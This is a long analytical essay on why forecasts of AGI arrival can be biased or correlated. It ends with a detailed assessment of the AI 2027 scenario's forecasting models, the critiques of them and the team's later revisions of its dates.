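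Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to develop intelligent computers, and had spent about $400 million on it by 1992. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and the US Defense Department began a large programme of its own. The Japanese project produced some impressive parallel computers but no breakthrough in machine intelligence. When it ended, some American computer scientists privately admitted that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to get more money from Washington.

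The theory explains that episode well, but promises about large neural networks also attracted investment, and the networks became far more capable. Whether a forecast attracts investment is therefore a poor guide to whether it will come true.

Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough" describes how doubt about a technology varies with people's distance from the work on it. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his study of nuclear missile guidance, he found that the people who produced the accuracy figures knew the weaknesses in them. People committed to the missiles but further from the measurements had fewer doubts, while people who were alienated from the programme or backed another weapon had many. On a chart of uncertainty against distance, this pattern appears as a dip in the middle.

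For AI, MacKenzie's certainty trough suggests that investors and company publicists will be more certain than the researchers who run the experiments. That is plausible, but people in this debate don't fit neatly into his three positions. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis were researchers before they ran companies, and some of the people closest to the newest systems are the most confident that AGI is near. Being in the trough also doesn't make someone wrong. In Benjamin Todd's comparison, company leaders' recent predictions did better than those of the public and superforecasters, who were much further from the work.

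Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared forecasts by Kurzweil and Hans Moravec with Jewish and Christian apocalypses in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found in both a dissatisfaction with the present world and the expectation of a radically new one, where people will have new bodies. Kurzweil's language sometimes sounds religious. Fisher and Severini note that he answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, and that he called the singularity humanity's "destiny".

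The resemblance is strongest in Kurzweil's claims about immortality and the fate of the universe. It is much weaker in Good's argument, which doesn't involve anyone getting a new body. Resemblance is also no way to tell true forecasts from false ones, since many people used apocalyptic language to describe nuclear weapons, which were real.

If forecasters chose their dates out of hope for salvation, they would tend to place the singularity just within their own lifetimes, but Armstrong and Sotala's strict test found little sign of this. Geraci's comparison is more useful for finding claims where hope might have replaced evidence, such as Kurzweil's failed forecast about life expectancy, than for explaining the dates.

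All three accounts are open to the objection that explaining why people believe something does not show that it is false. Someone may have learned that the Earth is round only because everyone at school said so. Aaronson (2019), in *Book Review*, praises the journalist Tom Chivers for asking whether the ideas of the community around LessWrong are true, when most outsiders had asked whether they were quirky or offensive. That is the right way to judge an argument. But when someone offers the number of believers as evidence, how those people came to their belief becomes relevant.

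### The dispute over "The AI Timelines Scam"

In a 2019 LessWrong essay called "The AI Timelines Scam", the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that social pressure was making predicted dates for AGI too early. She said she had suggestive evidence but no proof.

Taylor first argued that saying AGI will arrive soon makes a project seem worth more. The neuroscientist Henry Markram made a similar prediction in 2009, when he said he could simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union later chose his Human Brain Project for one of its largest research grants, but the simulation was not finished on time. Taylor also used the Fifth Generation project to show how fear of a rival can increase funding.

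She was especially suspicious of an organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, on the grounds that publishing them would help people build it. Outsiders can't check such a claim. She thought most of the distortion came from motivated reasoning, with little conscious lying.

Taylor's other evidence was how the field treated critics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recalled that after he attacked AI research in 1965, colleagues at MIT "dared not be seen having lunch with me". She saw a milder version in replies to Gary Marcus, whom researchers criticised for pointing out the limits of deep learning without offering an alternative. Requiring critics to have their own plan for building AGI excludes anyone who thinks nobody has a good plan.

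Several people replied that "scam" was the wrong word for honest but biased reasoning. One of them objected that someone could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards late dates. This objection is strong because examples of pressure in one direction don't show the net effect. He also said that most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits, though another participant answered that nonprofits and universities also gain attention by calling a technology dangerous.

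Her comparison between Dreyfus and Marcus also has a problem, because researchers attacked Dreyfus when many of them believed machine intelligence was close, while some of those who attacked Marcus thought he was wrongly accusing them of believing that. Zachary Lipton, a researcher she quoted, agreed with much of the essay but said she had taken his words out of context, and she added a correction.

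Later events have mostly favoured the people Taylor criticised. Six years afterwards, one commenter who had been sceptical in 2019 wrote that Taylor had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects, and that the enthusiasts had been right about the direction whatever their incentives. The dates are still unsettled, because 73 percent of technology executives in a survey Taylor cited expected AGI within ten years, which means by 2029. Her account of the incentives can also be correct even if the people who had them turn out to be right.

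### Pressure towards later dates

In 2019 many researchers thought that early forecasts would damage their reputations. One reply to Taylor argued that late dates were the respectable view, especially among people who remembered the "AI winters", periods when funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much. It linked to public statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks that AGI was far away. A 2018 article it cited reported that Hinton and Hassabis said AGI was nowhere close. Hassabis already ran an AI company then, so his statement doesn't fit the simple theory that executives always shorten their forecasts. But none of these statements shows that the speakers privately expected AGI sooner, and they may have meant what they said.

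A reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* gives more direct evidence of concealment. The writer recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to the funder Open Philanthropy. They took early dates seriously but demanded confidentiality because they feared that saying so would attract others to AI without convincing them of the danger. This is one person's memory of a talk by unnamed speakers, so it can't show how common such concealment was.

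Yudkowsky had started that discussion in December 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, in which he asked people to challenge his view that Open Philanthropy's belief in late dates had controlled its funding before ChatGPT. He recalled its staff telling him that his institute would have to address the outlook represented by Ajeya Cotra's report, which had a median of about 2050, if it wanted a grant. That would give applicants a reason to sound less alarmed than they were.

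Others disputed this account. One reply said that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety was aimed at scenarios in which advanced AI arrived earlier or was more dangerous, partly because staff thought they could do more good there. Another participant pointed out that people outside the funder's influence had made even more conservative forecasts. In 2020 Cotra forecast training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Two years later, superforecasters expected the most expensive run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. Since the error was larger among people who didn't depend on the funder's money, the funder's preferences explain it poorly.

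Forecasters therefore faced pressure in both directions, and its strength depended on their audience. Someone who expected AGI in five years might have gained status at a start-up but lost it in a university department.

### When a forecast changes what happens

A forecast of AGI can change when AGI arrives. If investors believe it is close, they fund more chips and researchers, which may bring it closer. Moore's law worked partly this way. Chip companies and their suppliers planned around published roadmaps, and each firm tried to keep pace because it expected its rivals to do so. Their shared belief helped sustain the trend, though it couldn't have if smaller transistors had been physically impossible.

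A forecast can speed up progress and still be wrong. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2050 at the present level of investment, and a famous forecast of 2030 attracts enough money to move the date to 2040. The forecast has then brought AGI forward by ten years but is still ten years too early. The Fifth Generation project's rivals spent heavily without producing intelligent machines.

Group influence can also come from a race to build AGI. In 1993 Vinge argued that the advantages of superhuman machines would be so great that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Fisher and Severini call this a "competition explosion" and argue that the belief that AGI is near reinforces itself. A government that doubts it may still fund AGI in case a rival is right, and the rival then sees that funding as confirmation, even though neither has learned anything new about whether AGI is possible.

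A forecast can fail because people believe its warning and act on it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement by prominent researchers on the risk of human extinction from AI. Less than two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, cited the scientists' warnings as he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini complain that he presented a divided field as if it had one view. A rule that resulted from such a warning could delay the development it predicted.

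A forecaster whose date passes can conveniently claim that the forecast prevented the event. Von Foerster's doomsday forecast was partly a warning, but a change in birth rates would be poor evidence that it prevented doomsday unless somebody could show that the forecast caused the change. Forecasters should say beforehand what would happen without intervention and what would count as intervention. Anyone who later claims to have prevented something should identify a particular law, cancelled project or investment that wasn't made, and give a reason to think it caused the delay.

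### Finding the independent evidence

The first correction is to trace each forecast to its source. In 2017 Finland's foreign ministry published a paper on existential risk with two partners, one of them Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to the paper, the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. That figure came from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who directed the Oxford institute. A reader might count the government, the institute and the survey as three sources when there is only one. The paper included warnings about the survey's small sample and selection bias, but people often leave out such warnings when they repeat the number.

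The next step is to count the independent lines of evidence. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If their errors are uncorrelated, 20 forecasters count as 20 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2 they count as about four, and with 0.5 as fewer than two. At 0.5, no number of forecasters can count as more than two. Nobody has measured the correlation for singularity forecasts, so the formula can't be used to calculate how many independent forecasters there really are. But it shows why finding one forecaster with different data can be more useful than finding 50 who have read the same report.

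Readers can group forecasts that would be wrong for the same reason. Ten predicted dates that depend on the price of computing belong in one group, even if the forecasters have never met. A measurement of how much AI speeds up research belongs in another, because it could be right even if the trend in computing prices stopped.

Anyone who asks a group for forecasts should collect them before the discussion, as probabilities with reasons. The Future of Humanity Institute tried this in 2017. According to the person who ran the exercise, in a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the participants drew their probabilities for AGI without seeing anyone else's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Five of the eight fall between 2032 and 2035. The participants worked together and had presumably discussed the subject before, so they may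 have influenced each other's forecasts even though they answered privately.

After the discussion, the organiser should publish the first and second estimates together and ask people why they changed their minds. Learning a new fact is a good reason to change an estimate. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes people who follow others because they think the others know more from people who follow because disagreeing is uncomfortable. Changes of the second kind add no evidence. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* suggests using differences in how people respond to others' estimates to improve the group's answer, though people who resist influence can also hold on to a wrong estimate.

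Readers can also ask what dissenters would lose. Someone who forecasts AGI in 2080 may lose friends, a grant or a reason to keep the job if the rest of the group expects it soon, while someone who forecasts 2030 may lose colleagues' respect in a university department that regards such forecasts as hype. Agreement is stronger evidence in a group whose members have disagreed publicly without losing their positions. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating lunch with him where others at MIT could see.

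## A full assessment of one forecast, AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, the blogger who had named 1960 as the year the singularity was cancelled. AI 2027 describes, month by month, how AI could come to outperform people at everything by the end of 2027. The forecast is worth assessing in full because the team also published a model for estimating the date, paid two critics who found mistakes in the model, and has since moved its dates both later and earlier.

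### The story and the forecast

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50 percent faster than they would without AI, and by January 2027 three times as fast. Over the rest of 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The authors thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster than in the story. At a fifth of the speed, the events of the last nine months of the year would take almost four years.

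The first big milestone is a "superhuman coder", which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define closely. A company with 1,000 research engineers would have to be able to run 30,000 AI agents on 5 percent of its computing power. On average, each agent would have to finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Restated with the six-item checklist, the forecast looks like this:

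| Item | What the forecasters supplied |
|---|---|
| Event | A leading AI company develops a superhuman coder internally |
| Threshold | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast as the best engineer |
| Date | Early 2027 in the story |
| Probability | About 55 percent by the end of 2027 in one of Lifland's two models, before corrections |
| Conditions | No large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, no serious disruption to supply chains |
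| Resolution criterion | None that an outsider could apply |

That is far more than Musk, Hassabis or Altman provided. The missing criterion is still a problem, because a company could pass the threshold without telling anyone. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that nobody has yet built tests that could show whether their later milestones have been reached. The forecast's conditions could also keep it from being proved wrong. By late 2026, several company leaders were calling for a slowdown, and if one happens, 2027 could pass without showing whether the forecast was right.

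Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected AGI in 2027. In a note added to the site in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. A mode and a median can easily differ. For example, a forecaster might give 10 percent to the years before 2027, 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent to 2029 and 45 percent to later or never. The most likely year would be 2027, but the median would be 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50 percent.

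The story's year came from Kokotajlo's own judgement. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 by publication, but the team did not change the story. The published model was therefore more a check on the date than its source. Its results varied considerably between forecasters, who included three professionals from the company FutureSearch.

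| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Model based on time horizons | Model based on benchmarks and gaps | Overall judgement | 80 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| FutureSearch | None | 2032 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

None of the overall medians is 2027, and two of the three ranges extend beyond 2050. Someone who cites AI 2027 as evidence that experts expect superhuman AI in 2027 is using the story's date and ignoring the forecast published with it.

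### Extending the time-horizon line

The main evidence is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete. Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could do 15-minute tasks 80 percent of the time. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every three and a half months from 2024, though the faster rate was based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with a range from 2.5 to 9. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, acknowledges in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that critics accuse it of relying too heavily on straight lines, but defends such a line as "a great place for a forecast to start".

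Anyone can repeat the exercise with newer figures. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent success. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the number of doublings still needed is

log₂(2,000 / 12) ≈ 7.4

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts: 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019. At 89 days, 7.4 doublings take about 660 days. Requiring a horizon of three working years instead of one adds about 1.6 doublings. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent adds about 2.3, since METR found that horizons at 80 percent are roughly a fifth as long.

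| What AI must be able to do | Doublings from 12 hours | At 89 days each | At 131 days | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working year, 50 percent success | 7.4 | Late 2027 | Autumn 2028 | Early 2030 |
| Three working years, 50 percent success | 9.0 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 | Late 2030 |
| One working year, 80 percent success | 9.7 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | Spring 2031 |

The choice of starting year alone moves the date by more than two years. The recent rate is based on fewer models, but it includes the systems that companies have trained to work as agents. It may be a better guide if that training has permanently changed the pace, but the longer trend is safer if the training gave only a one-time boost.

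Even the fastest trend line doesn't reach a working year by March 2027, when the story's superhuman coder arrives. It reaches about 260 hours, or a month and a half of work, at 50 percent success. Jurkovic thought a month and a half might be enough, but at 80 percent success. Lifland's median requirement was ten years of work on METR's scale, with an 80 percent range from one month to 1,200 years. The ends of that range are about 14 doublings apart, which would take about five years at 131 days per doubling. Uncertainty about the required task length therefore matters more than uncertainty about the slope.

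Lifland first set the time horizon required of a coder at six months, because he thought an AI that could reliably do projects of that length in a real company could automate the coding there. He then raised the figure to ten years because he expected METR's test tasks to be easier than real ones. Jurkovic replied to this sort of argument that the people METR hired to set its human baseline reached a time horizon of only about 90 minutes by the same measure, so an AI might outperform many engineers long before its horizon reaches years.

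The trend is also passing the range that METR can measure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it reported only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. A working year is 125 times as long. In March 2026 METR also corrected its analysis, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Starting 20 percent lower delays the trend by only about a third of a doubling, or a month at the fastest rate. But the 89-day doubling time predates the correction, so the recent rate may be a little slower.

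### From test tasks to research

Test tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, but research often has neither. Lifland and Jurkovic cite evidence of how much this matters. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks that METR designed, AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. On METR's messier tasks, AI's best success rate in early 2025 matched the rate it had reached on tidier tasks 7 to 15 months earlier.

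Familiarity with the code also affects how long a task takes. When METR gave outside programmers real problems from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who normally worked on it. If the same ratio held for the test, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to about 40 minutes to two and a half hours of work by an insider. Lifland thought the ratio would shrink on long projects, since a newcomer has months to learn the code. That seems right, but it also means that a measured "hour" may represent different amounts of insider work at each end of the trend line.

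The forecasters' second model is meant to account for these differences. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, then adds the time needed to close each remaining gap at the 2024 rate of progress.

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 months | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
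| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

(Adding medians is only approximate, and the model shortens the total because it assumes that AI speeds up research along the way.)

FutureSearch expected month-long tasks soonest, but its total is by far the longest because its forecasters thought the step from passing a test to working in a company would be harder. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, they point out that even a well-defined project, such as making one piece of code run faster, involves choosing an approach, dividing the work among agents and putting the parts back together. They also warn that forecasters who work within a model find it hard to consider everything the model leaves out.

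This second model describes the problem better than a single line does, but most of its numbers are guesses. For the gap in feedback, Lifland used an AI model to multiply several ranges he estimated by intuition, and accepted the answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed roughly right. In December 2025, he and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

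### How the curve bends

Lifland gave a 45 percent chance, and Jurkovic 40 percent, that the doubling time would itself keep shrinking even without AI's help in research. In that case, they assumed, each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The total time never exceeds 10T, however large n is. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon therefore becomes infinite within 45 months of March 2025, by the end of 2028. Going from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten working years takes 16.3 doublings. These would take 37 months on this curve, ending in spring 2028, or 73 months with a constant doubling time, ending in spring 2031.

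In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the forecast, and this curve was his main target. Because the curve reaches infinity on a fixed schedule, the AI's starting ability hardly affects the result, which is a serious flaw whatever date the forecast gives. If AI in March 2025 had been a billion times worse, able to handle only tasks that take a person less than a millionth of a second, on the same assumptions it would still reach tasks that take a person ten working years only about eight months later.

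The forecasters replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* in December 2025. They conceded that their reasoning about the curve had been underdeveloped, but they now thought the curve deserved more than 45 percent. They argue that an AI much more capable than people would beat them at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which a constant doubling time can never produce. They also argue that long projects depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that has those skills for a one-year project has most of what it needs for a two-year one, whereas doubling from one minute to two may require new knowledge.

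The second argument is more useful, because the first could show at most that the curve must bend upwards somewhere, perhaps at horizons of centuries. The forecasters themselves had written in April that the first argument's relevance to the range they were forecasting was unclear. That argument also depends on what "infinite" means. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it does better than a person, so an AI that fails more often as tasks get longer has a finite horizon even if people fail more often than it does.

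The past data can't settle the question. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters agreed with him that many different curves can fit the data. Their newer model has the same problem. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 adjustable numbers in it and finds that changing just one, which controls whether the doubling time shrinks, could move its forecast for the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight adjustable numbers and is easier to understand, but it could also be wrong.

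### The speed-up from AI research

The other source of acceleration is AI's help with AI research, which AI 2027 expresses as a multiplier on the speed of algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Since AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, overall progress would be only about 25 percent faster. Whether the process then sustains itself depends on the returns to research.

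Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would multiply algorithmic progress by 8.5, and Jurkovic by 5.5. The model's code miscalculated this multiplier for the years before that point. For a multiplier rising from 1.1 to 8.5, the forecasters intended a value of 1.87 halfway through, but the code produced 3.06. The simulated AI companies therefore got much more help from AI in those years than the forecasters believed they would.

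titotal found the trouble by running the model backwards. It implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by considerably more than Jurkovic himself had estimated. Anyone can apply this test to a forecasting model, and the forecasters hadn't done so before publication. Correcting the mistake moved their median about nine months later.

Another critic, Peter Johnson, suggested further improvements, including a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. Together the changes moved the median in Lifland's time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent. The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

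The forecasters regard this as normal for a young field. They are right that 30 percent would still be a serious possibility, but a model whose median moves by 27 months when people check it should not have given anyone much confidence in a particular year. We also can't tell from the size of the move whether the corrected date is better, and that date still rests on the same uncertain curve and guesses.

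titotal's broader complaint was that people were basing decisions about their lives on a poor model. Lifland replied that they can't avoid the question. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI might do a lawyer's work, and refusing to put a number on it usually amounts to assuming a late date. On this narrower point Lifland has the better argument, but it supports having a rough estimate, not treating the model's estimate as precise. Both men recommend plans that would still make sense if AI arrived much earlier or later than expected.

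### Later, then earlier

The team replaced the old model at the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 models had, largely because the team now expected smaller speed-ups before that point. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) partly reversed this change. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. METR's figures had shown faster growth since the previous forecast, and the team now put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

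By August the team had added evidence from AI companies' revenue and from "uplift", which is how much AI raises its users' productivity (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The dates became only slightly earlier, but the team felt somewhat more confident in them.

| Revision | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lifland's time-horizon model: August 2027 to February 2029 | Diminishing returns to research |
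| December 2025, old model | February to November 2029 | The mistake in the speed-up calculation |
| December 2025, new model | Three to five years later than the AI 2027 models | Smaller speed-ups before full automation |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods based on uplift and revenue |

These dates aren't all for the same event. Since December 2025 the team has forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. An AI could meet that condition without being 30 times as fast as the best engineer, as the earlier target required, so the new target is probably easier. If so, the forecast moved later during 2025 by more than the dates suggest.

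Revising a forecast in both directions is a good sign. Forecasters who only postpone a date, as Kurzweil did with life expectancy, are probably protecting their original claim. But Kokotajlo moved his median by more than a year within about four months, so any one of his dates is provisional. The revenue evidence is an improvement because it doesn't depend on METR's tasks or their 16-hour ceiling. Estimates of uplift are harder to trust when they come from companies' own staff, who can misjudge how much AI helps them.

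The AI Futures Project's list of posts shows no further timelines update as of 2 October 2026. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, so the group still had official attention after its most famous forecast date had moved later.

### How other forecasters compare

AI 2027 forecast much faster progress than most experts expected. By the end of its story, machines can do roughly everything that people can. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave that only about a 10 percent chance of happening by 2027.

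The Forecasting Research Institute's panel allows a more direct comparison because it forecast METR's own measure. The panel's median expert expected AI to reach eight hours on that measure by 2030. Jurkovic expected AI to reach about 30 times that, his threshold for a superhuman coder, in 2027 or 2028.

The experts' later dates are a reason for caution, but they don't refute the forecast. Benjamin Todd found that experts' forecasts of AI's abilities have tended to be too slow, and many of the experts answered before the 2026 results. The three FutureSearch forecasters are a better guide to what the evidence supported at the time, since they looked at the same model and data. Their overall median was 2033, five years after Jurkovic's, and most of the difference came from the gaps between tests and real work, which nobody had measured.

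### Grading the scenario so far

The authors judged that AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their story, and later put the figure at 70 to 90 percent. The story allows 23 months from publication to a superhuman coder in March 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, the same progress would take 35 months, until about March 2028. At 70 to 90 percent, the superhuman coder would arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028.

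Converting the pace into a date this way is generous, because AI does more and more of the research in the story. A delay in the early steps would also delay the AI help that speeds up the later ones, so a forecaster who expects progress to build on itself this way can't assume it will continue at a steady 80 percent of the predicted pace.

The authors graded their own forecast, as Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks did with theirs, which weakens the grading in all three cases. They concluded that events had moved more slowly than in their story, and this is more believable than a favorable verdict because it counts slightly against them. But they still chose what to count and how to combine progress in different areas into one percentage.

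Outsiders can easily check the forecast's revenue figure. AI 2027 gave OpenBrain revenue of $35 billion in 2026. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined annual rate of $100 billion, so at least one of them was earning at a rate of $50 billion or more. An annual rate in July isn't the same as a year's total, but the forecast looks too cautious on revenue, if anything.

The story's account of research is much harder to grade. In it, AI makes algorithmic progress 50 percent faster by early 2026 and twice as fast by the end of the year. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much work AI does, but nobody outside the companies can observe how fast their algorithms would have improved without it.

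A good grade for 2025 and 2026 is also little evidence that the forecast for 2027 is right. AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded through 2026, because it mostly extends existing trends up to then. After that, AI's effects on its own development dominate the scenario, and AI 2027 describes them as much less predictable. A sceptic who expected the same trends to continue but this feedback to die out would have earned nearly the same grade.

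Kokotajlo's earlier record deserves some weight. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a shorter scenario that anticipated models reasoning in written steps, training runs costing $100 million, and wide American controls on chip exports. AI 2027 says that the scenario also got many things wrong, but its front page lists only the successes, so a reader can't work out his success rate from it. Still, he foresaw the importance of reasoning models in 2021, so he knew something about how AI would develop. That doesn't mean he can predict when an intelligence explosion will happen, since there are no past examples of one.

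### The story and its audience

Alexander rewrote the scenario in what the authors call an engaging style, and they credit him with the fun parts. In the story, Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model, business gurus tell job seekers to learn how to manage AI, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. Such details make a future easier to imagine, but each one can only make the whole story less likely, because more has to happen as described. Lifland accepted this trade-off when he told AXRP that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He thought working through specific hypotheses was valuable even when a particular one was unlikely.

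Gary Marcus dismissed AI 2027 as a work of fiction. That describes its form accurately, and its authors never claimed to know what would happen. But it is a weak argument against the forecast, because the same team published probabilities, definitions and computer code that anyone could examine, and titotal found real mistakes by examining them. Readers have learned more about the forecast from that kind of criticism than from calling it fiction.

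The authors' credentials were prominent from the beginning. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Lifland as a superforecaster who ranks first in a RAND forecasting programme. This qualification is relevant because other people scored his forecasts. Alexander also introduces the investor Jonas Vollmer, whose firm invested early in Anthropic, as someone who had done a "more practical form" of AI forecasting. One successful investment is much weaker evidence of forecasting skill, and it gives Vollmer's firm a stake in how people value AI companies.

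Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, recommended the scenario in an endorsement on its front page. He said it could help people notice important questions, but he cautioned that nobody has a crystal ball and did not endorse the date. Vice President JD Vance also appears to have read it. In a May 2025 interview, he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by a guest on Douthat's podcast, apparently Kokotajlo. The forecast therefore seems to have reached the White House, where it may affect AI policy, but that is not evidence for the 2027 date.

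As the forecast spread, people tended to drop its qualifications. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, a summary of a January 2026 post, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead had to correct press reports about their revised dates and explain that they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. The journalists were careless, but the team could have expected people to remember 2027, since it put the year in the title and told one story in detail.

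The supporting evidence is also less independent than the number of names suggests. AI 2027 drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how events might unfold. These help find implausible steps in a story, but they don't measure how fast AI is improving. Both timelines models draw on METR's time horizons, as do the AI Futures Model and many other forecasts of short timelines. Jurkovic was also working part-time at METR when he helped write the forecast. If METR's tasks give a misleading picture of research ability, all of these forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

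There is little sign of a cascade within the team, however. Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch published different dates side by side, with reasons, and the authors offered prizes for alternative scenarios. In response, titotal wrote "Slopworld", though he said this scenario wasn't a forecast.

| Step | Finding | Strength of the evidence | What would change the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the claim | A clear milestone with stated conditions; 2027 was the most likely year, not the median | Strong: the authors' own definitions and tables | An outside test for a superhuman coder |
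| Extend the trend | AI handles a working year of test tasks between late 2027 and early 2030, at 50 percent success | Fair up to 16 hours, weak beyond | Reliable measurements on tasks that last weeks |
| Check the shape of the curve | Early dates depend heavily on doubling times that keep shrinking | Weak: several curves fit the same data | A run of doublings, each clearly faster than the last |
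| Check the feedback | AI's help with research could bring the date forward, by an unknown amount | Weak: the model relied on guesses, and a mistake in it cost nine months | Comparisons of similar research teams with and without AI |
| Compare expert opinion | Most experts expected later dates, including FutureSearch | Fair as a record of opinion, weaker as a guide to the date | New surveys that take in the results of 2026 |
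| Score the record | Progress at about 65 percent of the story's pace in 2025, then 70 to 90 percent | Fair for near-term trends, but self-graded | Independent grading, and events in 2027 |
| Discount the presentation | Good credentials and a vivid story, neither of which supports a particular year | Strong: the authors' own medians were later than the title | A scored list of all Kokotajlo's past forecasts |
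| Look for independent evidence | Many short forecasts share METR's data | Fair: the shared source is plain, its effect on the dates less so | Revenue and other measures that point to a different date |
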